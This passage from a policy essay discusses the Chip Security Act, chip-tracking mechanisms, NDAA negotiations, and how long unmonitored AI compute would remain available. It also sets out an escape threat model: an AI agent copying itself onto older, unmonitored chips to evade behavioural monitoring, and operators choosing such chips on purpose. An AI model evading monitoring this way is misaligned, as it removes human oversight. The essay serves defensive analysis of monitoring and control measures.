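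The committee's text of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can show whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections would count. Rehman (2026) quotes the relevant passages in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, so that smugglers have no time to move chips.

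The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mechanisms required by the bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Even if he is right that chips can be tracked, that doesn't show they can be stopped safely.

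The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. Negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, and Rehman expected the final text in December. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill by mid-October. Support for stricter chip export controls in the defence bill grew during November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

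Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, argues against including the Act in the NDAA. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, and says foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the restrictions. He fears that new rules on chips would have the same effect.

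The Act would do little directly for behavioural monitoring. It concerns the location of chips in foreign countries, so it would not have affected OpenAI's use of its own chips in the United States before the Hugging Face intrusion. If it passes, chipmakers and regulators could still gain experience with mandatory security mechanisms.

### Chips outside the scheme

A monitor covers only the chips that have one. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of development to displace older ones from frontier AI work, and the older chips could remain useful for smaller models after that.

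New chips would quickly outnumber old ones if recent growth continued. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grows 2.3-fold each year. Suppose no old chips retire, and either all or half of the new computing power has monitors:

| Years after monitored chips go on sale | Unmonitored share if all new chips have monitors | Unmonitored share if half do |
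|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 43% | 72% |
| 2 | 19% | 59% |
| 4 | 4% | 52% |

Even in the first case, the amount of unmonitored computing power doesn't fall. Its share shrinks only because the total grows, and a language model can run on a tiny part of that total. An agent that copied itself to another company's older chips would no longer be monitored, and a dishonest operator could choose to use older chips.

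Some manufacturers might also refuse to take part. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. If monitored chips were slower, more expensive or less trusted, customers would have a reason to buy from manufacturers that don't take part. Ansari warns that hardware rules depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may no longer be true when the mechanisms are ready. The opportunity ends around 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in the optimistic one.

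A developer could protect its own models without waiting for the whole market to adopt monitored chips. It could encrypt a model's weights so that only monitored chips can decrypt them, using the key-sharing methods that Petrie and Aarne describe. An agent could not then run a copy of the encrypted file on an older chip. Encryption would not help if the weights were already public or if an attacker stole them after a chip had decrypted them.
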